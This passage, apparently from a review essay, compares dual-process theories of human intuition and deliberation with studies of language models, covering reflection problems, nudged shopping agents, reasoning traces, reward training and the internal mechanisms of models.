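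On this model, people who judge a conclusion plausible but not certain are applying two standards to the same impression. A standard analysis of some of the same data did find that the effect of validity differed between the two sets of instructions (p = 0.017), which a dual-process theorist might have taken as support. In *The dimensionality of reasoning*, Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018) also varied memory load and decision time in three further experiments, and state-trace analysis again required only one variable.

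However, the number of variables may differ from the number of mechanisms. Two systems could both contribute to a single impression of strength, and the graph would show one curve. Researchers could also mistake one network for several systems, because a single network may contain several quantities that vary independently. In *State-trace analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) used simulations of a simple neural network to examine whether researchers can safely infer the number of processes from the number of curves.

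### Models that produce both answers

A more direct approach is to model the process that might produce each answer and compare the model's predictions with people's choices. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) did this with data from two-response experiments in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*. In their models, evidence for the logical answer and for the wrong answer builds up separately, and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a set threshold first. The process runs once for the quick answer and again for the slow one.

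Purcell and colleagues compared six versions of a model of how people give a first, intuitive answer and then a second one after deliberating. The default version used the same settings for both answers. Others let the rate at which evidence builds up, or the strength of inhibition, differ between the two answers, as might be expected if deliberation works differently from intuition. Still others made such differences depend on how confident the person was in the first answer. The default version fitted best for about 70 percent of people. For a minority, a version in which confidence in the first answer determined how much evidence the second required fitted best.

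Neither version requires a separate mechanism for deliberation. People in the minority seem to adjust how much evidence they need, which fits two modes of one mechanism. These results are preliminary. The researchers compared the models with a score that penalises extra settings, so the default version could score best because there was too little data from each person to reveal a real difference. They were also still checking whether their method could recover known settings from simulated data, and until it can, a best fit for the default version is only suggestive.

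Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. In their model, all the available information interacts at once until one option is clearly favored, and this model gave the best account of most people's decisions under both instructions. People made better choices when they deliberated. Their response times and confidence also matched the model more closely when they deliberated, which is a little surprising because the model's rapid, parallel processing sounds more like intuition.

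### What time pressure can and cannot show

A correct answer given within three seconds, or while remembering a pattern of dots, shows that people can reach that answer without long or demanding thought. Like the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, it does not show that a different system produced the answer. Bago and De Neys had to base their time limit on reading speed because dual-process theories describe Type 1 only as faster than Type 2 and don't specify its actual speed.

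In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) tested whether time pressure prevents step-by-step reasoning or only makes it less accurate. People learned which neighbouring lights in a chain of five were always in the same state and which were always in opposite states. They then predicted one light from another, up to four steps away. Half of the 162 people had five seconds for each prediction, and half had no limit. The problem had no tempting intuitive answer, so anyone who did not reason through the steps should have been right only half the time.

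If people work through every step but make a mistake at each with probability p, two mistakes cancel out. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is then

P(correct) = ½ × [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

If the chance p of a mistake at each step is 0.1, people should be right 90 percent of the time after one step and 82 percent after two. If hurrying raises p to 0.3, these figures fall to 70 and 58 percent. In the experiment, the time limit lowered accuracy at every distance, and slightly more for neighbouring lights. Prystawski and Goodman had expected it to do little harm to predictions about neighbouring lights and much more to those about distant ones. They concluded that hurried people probably still reasoned step by step, but made more mistakes at each step.

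The experiment cannot establish this because the researchers counted every late answer as wrong. Late answers would lower accuracy even for neighbouring lights, without any change in how reliably people reasoned. Five seconds may also have been long enough to deliberate, since people with no limit typically answered in about 3.5 seconds. Setting a shorter limit and analysing only the answers given in time would better test whether each step became less reliable.

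## Language models in psychological tests

A time limit makes a person less likely to deliberate, but it can't rule deliberation out. With a language model, researchers can at least rule out written deliberation by asking for the answer alone. They can then compare the same model's performance when it writes a reasoning trace first.

### Reflection problems without written steps

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) made this comparison in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They gave ten OpenAI models and 455 people 150 newly written problems, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. Some had the same form as the bat-and-ball problem. Others involved doubling. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days, but the answer that comes to mind is 30.

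| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003 version) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

A model has to be fairly capable to make the intuitive mistake that people make. The oldest and smallest models gave the intuitive answer less than 5 percent of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question.

The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out some working without being asked. When the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95 to 88 percent correct, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. Writing out steps helped GPT-3 more. When the researchers suggested using algebra, its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent and its intuitive ones fell from 80 to 29 percent. Many of the remaining answers were wrong in new ways, because GPT-3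 chose a poor method or made mistakes carrying it out.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had well-developed intuitions, much like those of people who have practised similar problems. To imitate practice, they showed GPT-3 solved problems of the same type before the one it had to solve. On problems like the bat-and-ball problem, its accuracy rose from 0 to 78 percent after 30 examples. The model's weights did not change, so it learned only from the examples in its prompt.

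GPT-3 may have learned only a formula, since the answer to these problems is always half the difference between the two sums. This could be tested by following the 30 examples with an easier problem that looks the same, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00. The ball then costs 10 cents. A model that answered 5 cents would be solving the problem it had practised, not the one it was given, which is closer to a habit than the original mistake is.

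The same researchers came close to such a test with 50 questions that each contain a false detail. One question gave the wrong location for the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona, and a model that missed the error was expected to answer "Antoni Gaudí". If a model gave the expected answer, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is, to check that it had the information needed to notice the error. GPT-3 missed the false detail in 72 percent of the questions even though it gave the relevant fact when asked separately. ChatGPT-4 answered 88 percent correctly. Telling GPT-3 to look for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18 to 54 percent.

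These mistakes resemble slips of habit, because a familiar question seems to trigger its usual answer and the model fails to use knowledge that would have corrected it. But the answer has no outcome that the researchers could make worthless, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would keep giving the answer if its outcome lost its value.

### GPT-3 as a planner

Hagendorff and colleagues describe GPT-3 as intuitive, but Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, describe it as deliberate. They gave it a written version of the two-step task with treasures as rewards and concluded from its choices that it used a model-based strategy.

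These descriptions are compatible because the reflection problems test whether a model avoids a tempting answer, while the two-step task tests whether its choices reflect the structure of the task. A model may be able to use that structure without writing out any steps, as the practised people in the experiment by Economides and colleagues seemed to plan without much effort. The evidence for planning is also limited. Each simulation lasted 20 rounds, compared with about 200 for people, so it contained only about six of the rare transitions that distinguish the two strategies.

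*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on the two-step task and six other psychological experiments. On its planning scale, 0 matched random choice and 1 matched the average person. Larger models generally planned more, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person.

They then tried two instructions on five of the models. Asking a model to break the problem into smaller steps raised its planning score by 65 percent on average. Asking it to step back, identify the principles involved and then reason from them raised the score by 119 percent. On a probability estimation task, smaller steps helped more, with a gain of 9 percent compared with 3 percent for stepping back. If these differences are real, the kind of reasoning a model writes matters, not just whether it writes any. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the result an initial observation. The instruction to step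 back also comes close to telling the model to work out how the task is structured, which is what the planning score measures.

A low planning score would not have shown that a model had habits. The researchers never retrained the models but added each choice and its result to the prompt, so every model had a written record of the whole game. People doing the two-step task have to retain what they learn between rounds. If repetition changes a model's weights in a way that resembles habit, an experiment that keeps the weights fixed cannot detect it.

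### Reasoning effort and nudges

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used models' adjustable reasoning settings to study nudges, which change how options appear without changing the options. They built shopping agents, in which a language model reads and clicks on web pages for a user. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company.

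Each of 3,600 agents visited a mock online grocery and chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. In one version of the shop, the page opened with one product in each pair already selected. In another, one product had a label for the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents unaffected by the promotion would choose the promoted product half the time.

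| Version of the shop | Chose the promoted product, reasoning off | Chose the promoted product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. Preselecting a product should work mainly on an agent that doesn't think about the preselection, while a label can work only if the agent considers it. They conclude that more reasoning changes which nudges affect an agent but doesn't make it more resistant to nudges in general.

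The effect of reasoning differed greatly between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent, so the nudge no longer had any effect. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 99 percent of the time, up from 91 percent. Reasoning weakened the preselection nudge mainly in the larger models. It strengthened the label nudge mainly in the smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models already followed the label nearly always. The pattern that fits dual-process theory therefore comes largely from averaging over models that behaved differently. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory.

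Following the label may not be a bias. The user asked the agent to look at the products and choose the ones it preferred for a meal with friends. Customer satisfaction is relevant to that choice, and an agent with little other information could reasonably rely on it. Keeping a preselected product is harder to justify, but the user gave no reason to reject it.

The experiment would test goal-directed control more directly if the user's request made one product worthless. Suppose the user mentioned that the friends cannot drink cow's milk, but the shop had preselected it instead of oat milk. An agent that kept the cow's milk would be failing to adjust to the outcome's value, and the effect of reasoning on that failure would be easier to interpret.

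### When reasoning models do worse

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning helps language models with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The study tested nine models on three sets of questions. HiToM includes deceptive characters and beliefs about beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

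The clearest comparisons come from the Qwen3 models, which can answer with thinking mode on or off using the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are separate models, and only R1 is a reasoning model.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 56% → 48% | 59% → 68% | 69% → 55% |
| ToMATO | 71% → 65% | 73% → 71% | 78% → 75% |
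| ToMBench | 67% → 73% | 75% → 78% | 76% → 80% |

Reasoning raised scores on ToMBench, lowered them slightly on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. Some of the smaller differences may not be meaningful, since the paper reports DeepSeek-V3's HiToM score as 69.4 percent in one comparison and 66.5 percent in another.

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning is part of the problem. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 model scored 84 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69 percent at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48 to 71 percent, well above its score with thinking off.

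The limit on output length may explain some of these results. Where they could, the researchers capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, so some of the long responses may have been wrong because the model ran out of space before it reached an answer. Making a model answer after 1,500 tokens would then help simply because it guaranteed an answer. The ToMATO results are less open to this explanation, since errors there were less concentrated in long responses. However, they show only that reasoning brought no benefit, not that too much of it does harm.

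A similar problem arose with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The paper reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi passed a certain size, and that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached that size. Critics replied that moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full answer for 15 disks would list at least 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. They also pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When a test accepts only a complete list of moves, a failure could mean that the model has not learned the procedure or only that it can't write out every move.

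Gong and colleagues found better evidence of a routine when they removed the answer options from HiToM. Accuracy rose from 55 to 69 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48 to 63 percent for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, but fell from 56 to 51 percent for Qwen3-8B with thinking off. In one example, the model looked for reasons to support particular options when it was given them, but followed the story step by step when it wasn't. A reasoning model may have learned to respond to a list of options by comparing them, even where that works badly. Removing the options may also have shortened the reasoning, so the limit on output could still explain part of the gain.

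On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. Turning thinking on therefore gained about 1.3 correct answers for every one it lost. In two-response experiments with base-rate problems, the people Bago and De Neys tested corrected about three answers for every one they changed from right to wrong. The comparison is rough because a model with thinking on does not start from the answer it would have given with thinking off.

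### Associations and definitions

In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) looked for two systems in what a model knows about words, rather than changing how it reasons. They built three word networks for people and for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first network, based on free association, linked words that bring each other to mind, such as "doctor" and "sick". The second linked each word to the words in its definition, and the third linked words by category, such as "doctor" and "neurologist". They treated the first network as System 1 and the other two as System 2.

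Merging any two of the human networks lost information about how the words were connected, but in both models the association and category networks overlapped enough to merge. The researchers also measured gender stereotypes by simulating how strongly a word such as "man" or "woman" would activate words such as "doctor" or "nurse". The human stereotypes were weaker in definitions and categories than in free associations across all four topics, while the models showed no consistent pattern.

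These results do not show that people have two systems and models have one. The human associations came from thousands of volunteers, but the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English. Three networks from such different sources would probably differ even if people had a single kind of memory. The models produced their own associations, definitions and categories, which may be why their networks overlapped more. Defining a word also may not require deliberation, since someone who knows the word well may define it at once.

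### What a model may have read about people

A model may behave as people do because its training text describes how people behave. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* compares people's ratings of decisions made by intuition or deliberation with those of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The models' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points, respectively, on an 11-point scale. The researchers suggest that the models had absorbed their preference for deliberation from written language. A model could absorb this preference even if it never deliberates.

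Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, turn this objection into a test. They start from an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious after then reading a relaxation exercise. They asked models from other developers, which reported no knowledge of the experiment, to predict how a person would score. Those models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have continued a familiar kind of story without anything resembling anxiety. The experiment cannot distinguish this from the human process, because either would produce the same scores.

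Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that describe a machine's state in psychiatric terms or produce a comparable state in a machine. None ran a test that ruled out the influence of training text. In nine, training text could not explain the results, because the machine had never been trained on text or every condition received the same input. Two language models rated the studies, and no person checked the ratings.

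The review did not cover tests of reasoning, but the objection applies to many of them. GPT-3's wrong answers to the reflection problems are an obvious example. Writing new problems prevents a model from recalling a particular answer, but accounts of why people say "10 cents" may still have influenced its answers. ChatGPT-4's scores are harder to explain as imitating people, because most people got these problems wrong. But those accounts also contain correct solutions, so high scores do not show that the model worked out the answers.

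Marketing and psychology texts often describe how shoppers respond to defaults and customer ratings, so the shopping agents could have learned to respond the same way. The objection is weaker against the difference between high reasoning and no reasoning, because the page and the user's request were the same in both cases. But an agent that writes out its reasoning may draw on descriptions of how a careful shopper thinks.

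Results that differ from the human pattern are often more informative than results that match it, because they show that a model is not simply reproducing human answers. They do not reveal what process the model uses. In the post *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, researchers report that models respond differently from people to cues about strategy and have different biases.

### A devaluation test for a trained agent

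Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that would be much closer to the work on rats. The agent would learn by earning rewards for its responses to cues, with no text describing what a habit is or how to behave. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy would train for much longer. The researchers would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling each copy that it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

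The experiment is meant to separate weak goal-directed control from strong habit, which are hard to tell apart in people.

| Test | If goal-directed control is weak | If habit is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Keeps responding after either | Keeps responding only after long training |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knowledge is poor | Knowledge is intact |
| Switch off the link from cue to response | Still responds for the worthless outcome | Stops responding for it |

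Training text could still influence the first two results, because it describes habits as growing with practice and surviving a change in value. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training and test it in the same way. If that copy also kept responding, the training would not be needed to explain the behaviour. They rely most on switching off the link, because this changes the agent but not the text it reads. However, researchers would first have to find a part of the network that carries the habit and little else, which is rarely possible in current models.

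The devaluation experiment had not been run when its design was published, and devaluing the outcome may be difficult. An experimenter can devalue a rat's food away from the lever, but training by reward acts on a model's own responses, so a phase with zero reward might weaken the trained response directly. Continued responding would then be hard to obtain, and a drop in responding would not show that the model had considered the outcome's value.

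Telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless avoids that problem, because the information enters its context without changing its weights. If the agent stopped responding at once, even after long training, the information in its context would have overridden the practised response in its weights. If it kept responding even though it could correctly state that the outcome was worthless, it would show something close to what researchers mean by a habit in people. Repeating the test with thinking mode on and off would show whether writing out its reasoning helped the agent to stop.

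## What training and design reveal about fast and slow answering

Researchers can vary how a language model is built and trained to help investigate whether deliberation needs a separate component, whereas they can't rebuild a person to find out. They choose how many layers the model has, what its training rewards, and whether one network or two produces the answer.

### How many steps fit into one pass

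Suppose a model reads a list of moves that rearrange five cups on a table and has to say where each cup ends up. Each move acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, so the obvious method takes one step per move. A model that writes a reasoning trace can write down the arrangement after each move and use it to work out the next. If it answers immediately, it has only the fixed number of layers in its forward pass. A longer list gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

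*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that intermediate tokens can extend what transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are able to compute. The size of the gain depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
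| None | Only what a "shallow" circuit can, meaning a network of logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input is |
| About log n (around 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including following the cups |
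| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The claimed limits on transformers rest partly on standard but unproven conjectures, and the claims about what they can do assume a small change to the usual design. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached similar results for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a model can do any calculation that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small models on four problems. One layer was enough to tell whether a sum was odd or even, because a network can add numbers in any order and all at once. Problems like the cups needed many layers or a trace.

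*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many steps a model can work through in a single pass. The main task is equivalent to tracking five cups through a list of moves that can produce 60 arrangements, so a guess is right 1.7 percent of the time. The researchers trained small transformers to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and during training they supplied the correct arrangement after each move. Models with two layers could follow about 8 moves, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Models that wrote down each arrangement solved every length tested, up to 128 moves.

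One pass can therefore carry out more steps than the model has layers. A layer can merge neighbouring moves along the whole list at once, so successive layers reduce eight moves to four, then two, then one. The models can't have memorised the answers, since there are about 168 trillion possible lists of eight moves. This result counts against the argument by Hagendorff and colleagues that a model without a trace cannot work through steps. The models were tiny and trained on a single task, but they show that an immediate answer can come from a calculation with many steps.

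### What the theorems leave open

The limits apply as problems get longer, so they explain little about short ones. The bat-and-ball problem takes only two or three steps and a large model has dozens of layers, so a lack of depth is not a good explanation of why GPT-3 answered 10 cents.

The positive results also show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them, and in several of the experiments by He and colleagues it did not. In one variant of the cups task, a shallow circuit could get every answer right, but small models without a trace got only a quarter right on lists of 128 moves. The researchers also described the tasks in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Without a trace, no model got more than 3 percent right, even on a version that amounts to adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 60, which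 one pass can do in principle. A model's failure without a trace therefore does not show that the task requires one.

A trace did not guarantee success either. Qwen3-32B got 62 percent right with four moves and 29 percent with eight. He and colleagues write that all their results match the theorems exactly, but that claim is too strong. For example, small models that wrote down only some of the arrangements, at regular intervals, stayed at chance. Four-layer models could merge about 30 moves in one pass, so writing down every second arrangement should have been enough. Training probably failed to find the method.

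In the theorems, the extra power comes from running the same network again on its own output. That fits separate modes of one mechanism better than separate machinery. Evans and Stanovich could accept this too, with the trace serving as the model's working memory. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, uses complexity theory to argue that neural networks match the description of System 1, that symbolic systems match System 2, and that intelligence needs both. Someone might take the theorems as support for two systems as well, but a trace adds passes through the same network without adding a new kind of component.

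### What reward training changes

A base model is a language model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers. The reasoning model scores much higher, which raises the question of whether it has gained a new ability or uses an old one more often.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table uses invented figures for two problems to show how the models' ranking can reverse as k increases.

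| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on every mathematics test they used. The reward-trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it could solve in a set of school mathematics questions, and they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

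Some researchers conclude that reward training makes a model find good lines of reasoning more often but does not give it new ones, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model solves. Such training strengthens whatever came before a correct answer, which is close to Thorndike's law of effect, so a model may acquire its tendency to deliberate much as a rat is supposed to acquire a habit.

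But a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts has the ability only in a weak sense. A user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't pick out the right attempt, and we wouldn't say that a pupil who solved one problem in 50 knew how to solve them. Raising the success rate from 2 percent to 60 percent makes a model much more reliable, even if nothing in the successful answers is new. The results also come from the training methods and open models of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or better exploration might achieve more.

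One follow-up, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), shows that training which includes rewards can extend what a base model is able to solve. Its method finds problems the model can barely solve or cannot solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reward training to consolidate what it has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' explanation because the new reasoning came from the teacher. They had also found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning by copying a stronger model's traces.

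### Knowing how to check and knowing when

Gandhi and colleagues (2025) named four behaviours that strong language models share with human experts: checking a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting a smaller goal on the way to a larger one, and working backwards from the answer. Their paper's title calls these behaviours "habits" in the everyday sense. A habit in the strict sense does not adjust to results, so a model that backtracks because its last step failed is not acting out of habit in that sense.

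Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models already have behaviours like these. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity as it wrote them. For each kind, they looked for a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes it behave in that way. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), had used such vectors to change how often reasoning models backtrack and how uncertain they sound.

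The researchers then let the two models write an answer together. Wherever both predicted the same next token, they used that token. Wherever the models disagreed, the reasoning model's activity determined which kind of step was due, and the base model wrote the next token with the matching vector added. The result shows how much of the reasoning model's advantage the base model can recover:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

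On school mathematics problems, one base model scored 69.5 percent alone and 95.5 percent with steering, while its reward-trained version scored 97.2 percent. It therefore recovered 94 percent of the gap. Across four reward-trained models and three tests, the average was 76 percent, with steering on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Four other models had learned to reason by copying traces from a stronger model, and for these the average was about 8 percent. (The paper's figure of 11 percent matches the average with a fifth model included, which had both kinds of training.)

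When Venhoff and colleagues chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two models they checked, so the timing of particular behaviours matters. They conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, and that copying a teacher gives it new ways to reason.

The average makes the first conclusion look stronger than it is. The smallest model had a gap of only about 9 points to recover on one of the harder tests, and it recovered nearly all of it. The two largest reward-trained models had gaps of 22 to 35 points on the harder tests and recovered between 49 and 60 percent. The account therefore leaves out something about those models, either new abilities or just finer timing than a handful of vectors can express. The low figure for copied traces is also ambiguous because, as the researchers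 acknowledge, their method may have failed to find vectors that exist.

Venhoff and colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. In one, a very small adjustment to a base model's weights recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance. In the other, training on a single well-chosen example improved reasoning markedly. Changes this small should not have been enough if deliberation needed machinery that the base model lacked. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether a base model already has specialised parts for checking or backtracking, which it then learns to use through further training.

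### From written steps to immediate answers

Training can also turn slow answering into fast answering. Deng and colleagues (2023) and Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to immediately give answers that the same models or others had previously reached by writing out steps. People do something similar when, after enough practice, they see the answer to a bat-and-ball problem at once.

The number of layers in a model limits how far this can go. He and colleagues point out that a model trained in this way still answers in one pass, so no amount of training can take it beyond what one pass can compute. Their cups experiment shows roughly where the limit falls. On lists of 64 moves, the accuracy of models with four layers had collapsed, even though training had shown them every intermediate arrangement, while models with eight layers still got 89 percent right. The same argument applies to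 shortening a trace. Developers can cut repetition and stop the model once it has reached the answer, but when the only steps left depend on earlier ones, further cuts will reduce accuracy unless the model can compute the missing steps in one pass.

Human practice may not have this kind of limit. A person without paper can keep thinking about a hard problem for another minute, but a model that must answer immediately uses the same number of layers for every problem.

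An immediate answer that began as a written calculation is not necessarily a habit. Like the practised people in the experiment by Economides and colleagues, a trained model might be calculating or recalling a stored result. New problems help distinguish the two, because a model can't recall an answer it has never seen. A test for habit would have to change the goal. Suppose a model has practised giving the final arrangement of the cups, and the user adds that the last move was a mistake and should not count. A model that calculates what the user wants will leave the move out. A model is behaving much like an overtrained rat if it gives the practised answer anyway, even though it can repeat the correction when asked.

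### Two networks or one

Some developers build models that only answer fast, without reasoning first. He et al. discuss Jev, a "System One" model announced in September 2026, which reads its input in a single pass and returns a probability for every possible answer. It is meant for jobs such as sorting messages, where a reasoning trace would probably add little.

A more ambitious design gives the fast and slow processes separate networks. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one network handles the text, while a second, the coprocessor, reads the first one's internal state and sends back a set of vectors in place of a written trace. In the version that worked best, the researchers trained both networks together. They compared it with a single network that had the same number of extra vectors.

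| Test | Model family | One network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | GPT-2 | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen-3 | 38.5% | 38.6% |
| Average of five general tests | GPT-2 | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Average of five general tests | Qwen-3 | 40.7% | 49.4% |

In two of the four comparisons, the second network made almost no difference, although it roughly doubled the number of weights. The researchers conclude that it mostly adds computation, and report that a single network with the same total number of weights did better. The 8.7-point lead on the general tests with Qwen-3 is an exception. It may reflect training more than reasoning, since the same further training without a coprocessor lowered Qwen-3's scores, and the general tests mostly measure common sense and everyday knowledge.

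The coprocessor's messages had not specialised. The directions that accounted for most of the variation in one message also accounted, on average, for between 91 and 99 percent of the variation in the others. When the researchers penalised overlap between messages, accuracy rose from 51 to 63 percent on a puzzle that involves making a target number from four given ones (for example, 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7). The penalty brought no consistent gain in school mathematics, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that providing two networks does not guarantee a fast system and a slow one, since their simulated networks divided the work into planning and habit only under carefully chosen settings.

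This design was also a weak test of deliberation. It takes three passes no matter how many messages the coprocessor sends, so unlike a written trace, it can't carry out a chain of steps that grows with the problem. The networks were small, with at most 600 million weights each. A coprocessor that could run longer on harder problems might show more of an advantage.

### One network with two settings

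Most developers have instead kept one network and let the user choose how it answers. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2026) prompted 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, either directly or after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science.

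Yang and colleagues separate the wrong answers that reasoning corrected from the right answers that it spoiled. A Llama model with 1 billion weights corrected 29 percent of its wrong answers, not far below the 38 percent for one with 70 billion. But the smaller model spoiled 53 percent of its right answers, and the larger one only 7 percent. A model that ignored its first answer and guessed again among four options would correct 25 percent of its mistakes, so much of the apparent correction in the smallest models could be chance.

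The researchers take direct answers to show what a model knows, and the change after reasoning to show how well it reasons. Their account is close to the default-interventionist theory, since it assumes that a model retrieves a first answer and then adjusts it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the direct and reasoned answers came from separate prompts. Direct answers also aren't always retrieved, since some models followed the cups in a single pass.

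One comparison in the study suggests that training can improve slow answers while leaving fast ones roughly unchanged. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model built on a Qwen model of the same size. When it answered directly, it scored 77.7 percent, slightly below the ordinary Qwen 32B model's 79.5 percent. With reasoning, QwQ-32B scored 85.6 percent and the ordinary model scored 81.1 percent, mainly because QwQ-32B corrected 55 percent of its wrong answers and the ordinary model corrected 34 percent. A dual-process theorist would expect this pattern if training had strengthened a separate slow system. The same pattern would also appear if training had taught one network to make better use of the extra passes that a reasoning trace provides, since a direct answer has none.

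## Automatic and deliberate processing inside the network

The training experiments suggest that one network can learn to answer either quickly or slowly, but they don't show whether it handles information differently in the two cases. To find out, researchers have to read a model's internal activity, then change it and see which answers change.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied global workspace theory to Anthropic's Claude models. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and outside awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that all of them can use. People can usually put the contents of this workspace into words, so the researchers looked for activity in the models that corresponds to words the models might say, then tested whether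 the models also reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### How the Jacobian lens works

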